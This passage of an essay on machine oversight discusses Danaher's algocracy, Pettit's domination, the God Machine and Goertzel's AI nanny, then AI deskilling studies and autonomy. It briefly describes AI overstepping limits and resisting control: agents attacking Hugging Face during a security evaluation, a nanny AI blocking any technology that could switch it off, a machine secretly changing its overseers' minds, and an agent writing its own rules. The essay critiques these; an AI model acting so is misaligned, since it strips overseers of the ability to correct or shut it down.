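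Caplan had two good replies. In Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), he argued that "because I know best" is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". In *The Bossy Majority* (2006), he pointed out that majorities give orders too. A panel of economists that blocks a tariff is mainly stopping the majority from interfering with consumers. Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (2006) that majorities do boss people and that some bosses are legitimate, but still denied that knowing best makes them legitimate.

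The tariff example matters for machine oversight because many of the people a machine might supervise have power over others. When software stops an official from wrongly cutting off a family's benefits, it limits a power she holds on the public's behalf, which she has no personal right to use as she likes. She therefore has less to complain about than a school-leaver whom software sends to accountancy college. But someone still has to decide which cut-offs are wrong, which again raises the question of who is boss.

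Estlund's test is also much easier for some machines to pass than for others. No reasonable pilot doubts that TCAS can locate the other aircraft, and anyone can check its record. But people have no similar way to check whether a machine is right about how much tax the rich should pay.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Estlund's test concerns whether people could accept a claim to expertise. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is more concerned with whether they can follow what the expert does. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. Officials might adopt each system for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, and only gradually lose track of how decisions are made. Danaher argues that legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them,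 and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy because it reduces people's ability to do either.

Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is shelf space. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm. A tax office could become similar. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than that the software picks out likely tax evaders. They need to be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though not every detail of the code.

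One answer is to build systems that people can understand. Danaher accepts this is possible in principle, but he expects trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting programs to prevent it. Another is that the programmers hold the real power. Danaher replies that experts would then rule the public, which is what Estlund objected to.

He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the government's algorithms, an idea that language models have since made practical. He doubts it would help much, because people would depend on whoever made the assistant and might defer to it.

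Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures, so he weighs a loss of understanding against the benefits of these systems and doesn't conclude that governments should get rid of them. The benefits may include fairness. He cites the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated selection can protect minorities from biased investigators, but adds that programmers can build the same bias into software.

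Few citizens understand how their government makes decisions now, which is a harder problem for Danaher. He replies that this is a compromise we should overcome if we can. That is a reason to want more understanding, but it doesn't show that algorithms fall below a minimum that existing governments meet. How much understanding people need may also depend on what follows from the algorithm's decision. If software selects a taxpayer for an audit and she can then clear herself with receipts, she has less need to know why it picked her than if it fined her directly.

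### Pettit's kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), describes a loss of freedom that can occur even if those in power are wise, their methods are clear and they never interfere. Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, retells Pettit's example of a slave whose powerful but kind master could block any of the slave's plans but chooses not to. The slave can do as he likes, but only while the master stays kind. Pettit calls this domination and concludes that the slave is unfree.

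On Pettit's view, a law can restrict people without dominating them if they control it and can contest it. Similarly, a speed warning doesn't dominate drivers if its rules come from a parliament they can vote out. By contrast, a company that can close drivers' accounts whenever it likes dominates even the drivers whose accounts it never closes, because they have to avoid displeasing it.

It is less clear whether a machine can be a master. A program that applies a fixed rule has no moods, but the people who can rewrite the rule do, so in most present cases they are the ones who dominate. An agent that writes its own rules, as Luna did with its staff handbook, is closer to a master, although Andon Labs could still switch Luna off.

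### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, proposed a thought experiment that tests all these views. They imagine a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts and prevents grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide on such an act, the machine changes the person's mind or makes them forget the idea, and they never notice. It ignores lesser wrongs such as petty theft. The two philosophers don't expect anyone to build it. They want to know whether people have good reasons for disliking it. Their argument comes down to four steps:

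1. Interfering with people's freedom is bad, so only the prevention of something worse can justify it.
2. Being murdered, tortured or raped is far worse than losing the ability to do these things to others.
3. The machine interferes only to prevent such acts.
4. So its interference is justified.

They add, in a passage that *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes, that the law already denies people the freedom to commit serious crimes, and the machine only makes those crimes impossible.

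The bioethicist John Harris had already criticized the general idea in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that if people can't choose evil, choosing good is no virtue and they lose their autonomy too.

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, answer with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose someone decides against a murder because she sees that it would be wrong, so the machine that would have stopped her never has to act. She decided for the same reasons as a person in a world without the machine, so she seems to deserve the same credit. Harris had compared her to someone who is not free to leave a room because the door is locked, though she doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who decides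 to stay in that room still stays freely.

Harris (2016) replies in *Moral Blindness* that people can lose something without noticing. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you are less free even if you never try to travel. If someone replaces a dying patient's hoard of painkillers with sugar pills, the patient has lost the power to choose when to die, whether or not he would have used it.

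Both sides may be right, because they are discussing different things. Persson and Savulescu show that a person may deserve credit for a decision even when she couldn't have made the opposite one. Harris shows that lacking an option can be a loss. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* finds him inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. His examples also concern options worth having, such as travelling or ending one's own suffering, so they don't show that being able to torture a child has any value.

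*Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* makes a stronger version of the point about virtue, arguing that people under the machine could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. Because the machine changes minds secretly, a man who walks away from a fight could never be sure that he had made that choice himself.

Sparrow's objection, which I find the most serious, is that the machine dominates everyone. The techniques that stop a murder could also make people vote for the government or stay in a bad job. Persson and Savulescu suggested no check on the machine in their first paper, but in 2016 they proposed that an elected assembly regularly review it and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as torturing innocent people, would be on a permanent forbidden list, and others on a permanent permitted list. If assembly members were about to change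 either list, the machine would change their minds.

This gives the public some control over the borderline cases and protects certain freedoms from a bad government. But it also lets the machine alter the thoughts of the people who are supposed to supervise it. If it misclassified a debate about bombing a munitions factory as an attempt to legalise killing innocent people, the members would not know it had intervened. Germany's constitution also bars amendments to some principles, but Germans can still argue that it shouldn't.

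The argument also assumes that the machine would act only against grave wrongs, which Harris doubts. To tell murder from self-defence, it would have to reason for itself, and it might then reach a monstrous conclusion. His example is a machine that decides sight leads people into temptation and so makes all future children blind. The example is far-fetched, but people do disagree about what counts as a grave wrong. Many regard helping a dying patient end his life as killing, and many others regard it as mercy. Even if the machine answered such a question correctly, Estlund would ask what makes it boss.

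The alcohol interlock, a device that stops a car from starting when it detects alcohol on the driver's breath, is a real but much more limited version of the God Machine. It takes away the ability to commit a dangerous wrong, and few people think it makes sober driving less admirable. The driver knows the device is there, it doesn't read or change her thoughts, and a court that ordered it can have it removed. So one can reject the God Machine and still accept machines that prevent serious harm. Sparrow thinks we can learn little about more ordinary technologies from the thought experiment.

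### The AI nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has proposed building a machine with even more power. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) describes an AI somewhat more intelligent than people that would protect them from destructive technologies. The singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence starts to grow too fast for people to control or predict. The nanny would delay it until people understood how to make it go well.

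An earlier essay gives more detail. The nanny that Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketches has access to surveillance systems all over the world and controls a huge number of robots. It works to abolish disease and scarcity, blocks any technology that threatens its mission, and must hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel gives five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably stop technology from advancing.
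2. As it advances, people with less skill and money can do more damage.
3. People will become less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable.

Goertzel concludes that trying to build the nanny is probably a good idea. But even if all five premises are true, his conclusion also requires that the nanny do less harm than the dangers it prevents and less than other ways of reducing them. He mostly supports this by challenging readers to name a realistic alternative that is less "odious". He considers government regulators too slow, which may be true, but speeding them up would be a much smaller project than putting an AI in charge of the planet.

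His fourth premise is also doubtful. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in 2012 that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most or all of the problems of making a far more powerful AI safe. Goertzel answers that the nanny would modify itself very little, and that goals are easier to keep stable in a system that stays much the same. That is plausible, but the goals would also have to be right at the start. He admits that nobody can specify them precisely and calls this "a tough problem, without a perfect solution".

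Goertzel imagines a critic asking what happens if people discover a fatal flaw soon after switching on the AI nanny, and he answers only "Oops." Such a mistake could be permanent, because the nanny would presumably block any technology that could switch it off.

He includes two safeguards. The nanny must be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misunderstood its goals, and it must be strongly inhibited from doing things that a large majority would oppose if they knew in advance. But the nanny itself judges whether each safeguard applies, and the second gives minorities no protection.

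Goertzel's best reply is that people need government even though it is odious too. He also argues that power corrupts people because of human psychology, which an AI wouldn't share. But an AI can exceed its limits without greed or a desire for power, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026 did.

The comparison with government also leaves out the checks that make government tolerable. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and officials can refuse its orders. A nanny that controlled the robots would not depend on anyone's cooperation. It would be a master in Pettit's sense, and his objection would apply however kind it was.

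Raz's account supports a much narrower authority. Almost everyone has reason to avoid a man-made plague but is badly placed to judge which experiments might start one. A machine that could judge this reliably might have authority over laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, but that would not entitle it to run the world's factories or watch people in their homes.

### Consent, revocation and human authorship

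Consent best justifies machine oversight when a person's decision mainly affects herself. Sparrow accepts that people may bind their later selves within limits, so a gambler may ask an app to block betting sites and ignore her pleas to unblock them. Consent is a weaker justification when oversight is hard to refuse, as it is for couriers who need the work. Danaher notes that the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive let people sign away their right not to be subject to certain purely automated decisions. An employer with more applicants than jobs could have put such a waiver in every contract.

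When a decision affects other people, individual consent is often irrelevant. A court can order an interlock without the drunk driver's agreement, and a tax inspector cannot refuse to be audited. Savulescu and Persson could argue that a murderer's consent is irrelevant too. Such decisions need the public's agreement instead, which the public can later withdraw.

Consent therefore doesn't remove Pettit's objection unless people can withdraw their consent. Harris compares accepting the God Machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine would leave people almost all their freedom, but so does the kind master. Someone who voluntarily became that master's slave would be just as much in his power as someone forced into slavery.

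A right to revoke doesn't have to work at every moment. The God Machine would be useless if a furious man could switch it off just before an attack, and the gambler's app would be useless if the gambler could override it at midnight. Fighter pilots can turn off their collision-avoidance system before a flight, when they have time to think. A similar delay would suit many other systems, provided that people can use the right when the time comes. A hospital may have the right to cancel its software contract but be unable to use it because it has dismissed everyone who could do the software's work.

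Some would let the machine act only on rules that people have written. This helps when the rule is specific. A speed limit, for example, leaves a machine little to decide, and drivers know whom to blame if the limit is unreasonable. But a rule like "prevent grave wrongs" leaves nearly everything to whoever applies it. It also matters which people wrote the rule. Amazon's managers wrote the rules for its warehouse scanners, which did not reassure the workers who had to follow them.

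### Who answers for harm

Suppose prescribing software blocks a drug because of a supposed allergy. The doctor objects, but the hospital has given her no way to override the software, and the patient dies. It would be unfair to blame her. The manufacturer can say that the software makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the hospital can say that a regulator approved it, and the regulator can point to the tests. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when serious harm occurs and nobody seems to deserve the blame.

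Besides blame, the patient's family may want compensation, an explanation, and an assurance that the same thing won't happen to someone else, and some of these are easier to provide. Legislators can decide in advance who pays. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so people injured by defective software can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. To assure the family that it won't happen again, some person or body must have the power to change or withdraw the software.

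A hospital could try to close the gap by giving the doctor a right to override the AI. This is reasonable if she has the time and information to use it. But if she has two minutes per patient and must justify every override to a committee, the right mostly gives the hospital someone to blame. She should be held responsible for a decision only to the extent that she has real power over it.

People also need a way to complain. Danaher describes a proposal by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz under which anyone affected by such a system would be told about it, could examine the evidence and the logic behind the decision, and could appeal to an impartial judge. He worries that judges would have to rely on experts to understand the software. Judges already rely on experts in medical cases, though, and each side can call experts who disagree.

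Neither the God Machine nor the AI nanny could offer even this much. A person whose mind the God Machine had wrongly changed would never know there was anything to complain about. People the AI nanny wronged might know, but no court could enforce a judgment against it, and its builders would be dead long before its 200 years were up.

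## Whether people lose skills when AI does the work

A hospital that wants to be able to overrule or cancel its software needs doctors who can still work without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news article, reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Experiments show that people do worse without AI just after using it for 15 minutes. The evidence on months of use is mixed, and there is very little on years of use.

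### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Someone who does badly without AI may have lost a skill (deskilling) or never acquired it (never-skilling). Or they may still have the skill but not be trying as hard as they used to. AI can also teach people something, so that they do better without it than if they had never used it. Researchers need different tests to detect these effects.

To detect deskilling, researchers have to test how well people work without AI, both before they start using it and after a long period of use. Researchers also need a comparison group that never used it, because performance can change for other reasons, such as harder cases or a heavier workload.

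Testing the same people before and after they use AI would miss never-skilling. A trainee who learns to read scans with an AI's help will probably read them better after a year than on her first day, but she may still be far behind where she would have been without it. Researchers can measure this difference by randomly assigning beginners to learn with or without AI and then testing everyone without it. The same experiment would show whether the AI taught them anything. Neither question can be answered from their scores while using the AI, since a good system can raise the score of someone who learns nothing.

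Reduced effort is hard to tell from lost skill because both lower performance. One test is to pay people for correct answers when they work without AI. If their performance recovers immediately, they still had the skill. A quick recovery once the AI is removed also suggests that they had only stopped trying, since people rarely regain in a day a skill they lost over months. If a doctor overlooks a tumour, the patient is harmed equally in either case, but the hospital would need to know whether the doctor had lost skill or reduced effort to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

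### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths that could turn into cancer, most of which are called adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate is the standard measure of quality because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves past them.

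*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. After introducing the software, the centres used it on some days and not on others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards.

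The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma (the number of examinations that found one divided by the number that didn't) were 0.69 times as high in the second period as in the first (0.53 to 0.89).

Doctors with this much experience are unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such software become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they decide without it, which is mainly a drop in effort. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when software marked growths, and another in which people reading mammograms did worse when they expected help from software.

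The software may also not have caused the whole fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may withdraw the camera faster and see less, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw it. Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, considers this gap important in her appraisal, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, and suspects that the patients in the two periods also differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

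Another reason for doubt is that, with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is more than they found without it in the same months but less than they had found before they ever used it. Carelessness could explain this if the software made up for only part of it. But the figures would look the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas. A comparison with similar doctors who had no AI during those months could have shown which explanation was right, but the study did not include any.

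The fall was also concentrated among the five women doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. Their earlier rate had been unusually high, and unusually high rates tend to fall at the next measurement whatever happens in between.

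In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) classes findings from single studies like this one as signals that still need testing. That seems right, because the Polish result can't show how much of the fall came from using AI, though it is a good reason to look for skill loss elsewhere.

### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

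The Norwegian researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) 5 mm or larger, instead of using the adenoma detection rate.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds after AI relative to before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

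Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected doctors to learn from the software and keep some of the benefit. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while it was on. Their rate was also higher afterwards than before, at 36.3%, but the difference almost disappears once the comparison accounts for who did each examination. The three of them who had found the fewest polyps at the start did only 56 of the group's 476 examinations in the last phase.

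### Why the two studies may differ

The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A doctor who expects the software back tomorrow may keep the habit of waiting for its marks. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the software is gone. If they are right, a hospital that gives up its software has little reason to worry about its doctors' skills. But a hospital that uses it nearly every day and loses it occasionally, for instance when a server fails, is much like the Polish centres.

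The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to the software, in which case they would have no reason to get worse without it. They found no more with it than without it, and some of the doctors in the study were disturbed by its sound signal.

The choice of outcome could also matter. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find adenomas smaller than 10 mm, many of them too small to appear in the Norwegian count. If doctors who are used to AI stop searching for tiny growths, their adenoma detection rate will fall, but the number of larger polyps they find may hardly change. The Polish figures fit this explanation. Doctors there found about as many advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, after AI was introduced as before (0.063 and 0.062 per examination). But advanced adenomas are so rare that a real loss could have gone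 unnoticed.

Pedersen and colleagues sized their study to detect a rise of five percentage points while doctors were using AI, and it was less suited to detecting a small loss afterwards. Experienced doctors did about 1,050 examinations in each phase. By a rough calculation that ignores differences between doctors, a real fall of six points would have given a statistically significant result about nine times in ten, but a fall of three points only about one time in three.

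The confidence intervals in the Norwegian results also allow for some loss of skill. Before AI, the experienced doctors found a large enough polyp in 304 of 1,075 examinations, or 28%. The interval allows anything from a fall to 23%, at an odds ratio of 0.76, to a rise to 31%. For the less experienced doctors, it allows a fall from 32% to 27%. These doctors also had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss.

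The two studies may not contradict each other. An odds ratio of 0.8 lies within both the Polish interval and the one for experienced Norwegian doctors. If that were the true ratio, a doctor who started at 28% would fall to about 24%. But the studies measured different things, so the true ratio could differ between them.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments can avoid the problem of changing patients by giving everyone the same questions and assigning AI at random. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online.

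In the first experiment, participants worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had a chatbot in a sidebar for the first 12. The chatbot already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the last three alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

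The second experiment followed the same plan with a few improvements. The third used reading questions. Participants compared two short texts and chose how one text's author would respond to the other. They answered five of these questions with or without the chatbot, then three alone.

| Experiment | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
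|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap of 17 percentage points in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded participants who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to make sure that everyone analyzed could do basic fractions. But people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members.

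In the second experiment, the researchers gave everyone a short test before the AI appeared and used it to decide whom to exclude. The group without AI also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared at the same point as the chatbot. The gap shrank to six points, and it was about the same (78% against 85%) among people who had answered every question on the first test correctly. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

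This result is a small case of never-skilling rather than deskilling, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. Those who copied answers had missed the practice that the people without AI got from working through 11 problems by hand and seeing the correct solution after every mistake.

Some of the gap may come from a drop in effort. A skipped problem counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved, so giving up could account for up to half of the loss. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants earned nothing extra for a correct answer, so the experiments can't show whether they would also have given up on something important to them.

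How people used the chatbot also made a difference. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the chatbot said they mostly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems without it, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or explanations. Those who asked for answers also skipped problems more than twice as often as those who asked for hints. The groups had done about equally well on the first test.

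The participants chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that hints are harmless. Someone who finds fractions boring may be more likely both to ask for the answer and to skip a problem later. People who had the chatbot but ignored it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it. Neither group had used AI, so the gap most likely reflects a difference in ability or motivation. Those who asked for hints may have differed in similar ways from those who asked for answers.

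### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence on hints, because the researchers decided which pupils got them. Their experiment included nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some had an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some had a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and the rest had only their books and notes.

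Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than pupils who had books but no AI, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without help. Pupils who used the hint-giving version scored 127% higher in practice than those without AI and about the same in the exam. The hints prevented the harm, but these pupils had apparently learned no more than those with books, so a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much the hint-giving version helped them learn.

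Adults learning something new at work can also learn less when they use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, asked 52 software engineers to complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. All of them could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. Lenharo reports that in a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The engineers with AI did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

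The experiment was small, and the quiz came straight after the task, so it is unclear whether the engineers with AI would have caught up after a few weeks on a real project. Still, Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, had no commercial reason to want this result.

In medicine, nobody has done the equivalent experiment with trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas while using AI. Its priority for future research is how well they perform without AI after training.

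Studies of brain activity have attracted a lot of attention but add little evidence about whether people lose skills. Zhou mentions a study of only 54 people by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), in which those who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less brain activity than those who wrote without AI. But a person's brain may be less active during a task simply because she is doing less of it. To find out whether she has lost the ability to write, researchers would have to test her writing without AI.

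### The calculator reply

Few adults can do long division quickly on paper, and few regret it. Many people view the loss of other skills to AI the same way. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) apply this view to the Polish doctors in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to something else. They call this skill reallocation and compare it to what happened with calculators and autopilots. A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths might spend more time cleaning and exposing the bowel wall, or deciding which growths need treatment.

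In principle, this reply works even if the loss of skill is real. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it, a gain of eight percentage points. Suppose that doctors who are used to AI find six points fewer whenever it is off, as in Poland. If p is the share of examinations with the software on, patients as a group benefit when

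8p > 6(1 − p)

which is true when p is more than about 43%. A hospital that has the software on almost all the time would easily meet this condition.

However, the eight-point gain may be an overestimate. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the doctors in such trials may also have been using AI on other days, which could have made them worse without it. If so, part of the gain only recovers what they had lost. Subtracting the six-point loss would leave a gain of two points over doctors who have never used AI, and the software would have to be on in more than 75% of examinations for a net benefit. Zhou finds this hard to judge without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

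The reply fails when people need the skill to check the tool. Hardly anyone has to check a calculator, but doctors are supposed to notice growths that the software misses. In a letter printed beside that of van de Sande and colleagues, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors using AI may look for its marks instead of for growths. Those doctors would then miss whatever the software misses and could do little to oversee it. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe when hospitals do not preserve the skills people need if the software is absent, degraded or misleading.

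It also fails for skills that other skills build on. A pupil who never learns to work with fractions will have trouble with algebra, even with a good calculator. Liu and colleagues use this point to defend their choice of a simple task. They also note that AI can solve almost any problem and rarely refuses. Someone with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, but a chatbot will do that for her too, so she may get no practice at any part of the problem.

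Finally, the reply holds only if people use the time and attention they save for something at least as valuable. The Polish data show no sign of this, although the researchers did not measure how thoroughly doctors exposed the bowel wall. A hospital could just as easily use the saved effort to see more patients each day, which might be worthwhile but would not make the doctors better at anything else.

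### Minutes, months and years of use

People who let AI do a task learn less from it and do worse immediately afterwards. The evidence for this is strongest when the AI is used for only minutes, because researchers assigned it at random and found the same pattern in arithmetic, reading and programming. It is less certain that the effect lasts until the next day, since Liu and colleagues tested people straight after taking the AI away. However, they cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for their coursework still did worse later.

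The two colonoscopy studies are the best direct evidence on how months of AI use affect trained professionals. They make it plausible that doctors who use AI on some days become less careful on the days without it. They give little support to the idea that a few months of using AI destroys a skill practised for decades. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń and two of his co-authors wrote that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and asked for rigorous trials. In the original article, they had suggested having doctors switch between periods with and without AI in random order.

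Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies for three years after doctors started using AI. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without the software did not decline. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster than before, while those who found few did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls this a reassuring signal. It is some evidence against a large loss of skill, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a smaller loss.

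The clearest case of skill loss over many years comes from software that was not AI. In a 2018 study that Lenharo describes, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his co-workers studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This is deskilling in the strict sense, as Bainbridge's argument about plant operators would predict. We can't tell from one group of accountants how common deskilling is, or whether people who use AI for only part of their work will also lose skills.

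Chatbots that can do much of a professional's work have existed for less than a decade, so nobody can yet know how using them for ten years affects people. A good study would also need a comparison group that does similar work without AI. Such people are getting harder to find, and researchers have little time to test them before they start using AI.

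## Which kinds of dependence reduce a person's autonomy

Dependence on a machine threatens a person's autonomy when she can no longer tell whether the machine serves her values, or can't refuse its help when it doesn't. The accountants who forgot parts of their job after a decade with automated software had lost a skill, but they may have been running their own lives as well as before.

### Three accounts of autonomy

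Harry Frankfurt argued in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) that people differ from other animals because they have desires about their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One is glad to have the craving. The other hates it and wishes it would not move him, so when he takes the drug he is acting on a desire he rejects.

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper values. On this account, wanting to live under the discipline of a monastery or an army does not by itself make someone less autonomous. By the same reasoning, a woman who lets an AI plan her week may be as autonomous as one who plans it herself.

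But someone else may have produced her approval. For example, a company could design an assistant that gradually persuades users that planning is beneath them. In earlier work, Dworkin required that a person's approval not result from manipulation or deception. This requirement helps with clear cases, but everyone gets their values partly from parents, friends and advertisers, and it is hard to say where influence becomes manipulation.

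Other philosophers define autonomy by what a person is able to do. Diana Meyers, in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), describes it as a set of skills for finding out what one wants, deciding what kind of person to be, and acting on the answers. These skills include imagination, memory, reasoning and the ability to stand up to other people. People have them to different degrees and can improve them with practice. Losing skills to AI looks more dangerous on this account than on any other, provided the lost skills are among those Meyers lists.

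Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected a third family of views in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On these views, autonomy does not require self-sufficiency, because people become and stay autonomous by depending on others. Children learn to judge for themselves from adults who take their opinions seriously, and adults find out what they think by talking to friends. But some relationships damage autonomy, as when a husband mocks every decision his wife makes until she stops trusting her own judgment. Mackenzie later argued that autonomy requires people to regard themselves as entitled to decide, which is difficult without some self-trust. Stoljar goes further and holds that a choice based on oppressive ideas, such as ideas about how women should behave, may not be autonomous even if the person endorses it.

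### The erosion argument

The fear that dependence on AI makes people less self-governing comes down to a short argument:

1. Someone who depends on a system stops using one of her capacities, so it weakens or never develops.
2. She needs that capacity to govern her own life.
3. So her dependence makes her less self-governing.

Satellite navigation fits the first premise fairly well. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. Heavier users' spatial memory also declined more over the next three years, but only 13 people took part in that follow-up. People with a poor sense of direction may use satellite navigation more in the first place.

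Losing the ability to read a map doesn't make most drivers less autonomous. A woman who can't read a map still decides whether to visit her mother or stay at home. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Who's in Charge?* about people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. In their view, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her or to act on her values. Navigation might be such a skill for a mountain guide who loves finding her own way.

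A patient who trusts her doctor has usually lost no ability, because she never could diagnose herself. She doesn't need to, but she does need to be able to say what she wants from treatment. Suppose she has cancer, and a drug would probably give her three more months but leave her too ill to attend her daughter's wedding. Her doctor knows more about the drug than she does, but he has no special knowledge of how much the wedding matters to her. She gives up nothing important by letting him set the dose, but if she lets him make every choice like the one about the wedding for years, she may stop asking herself what she wants.

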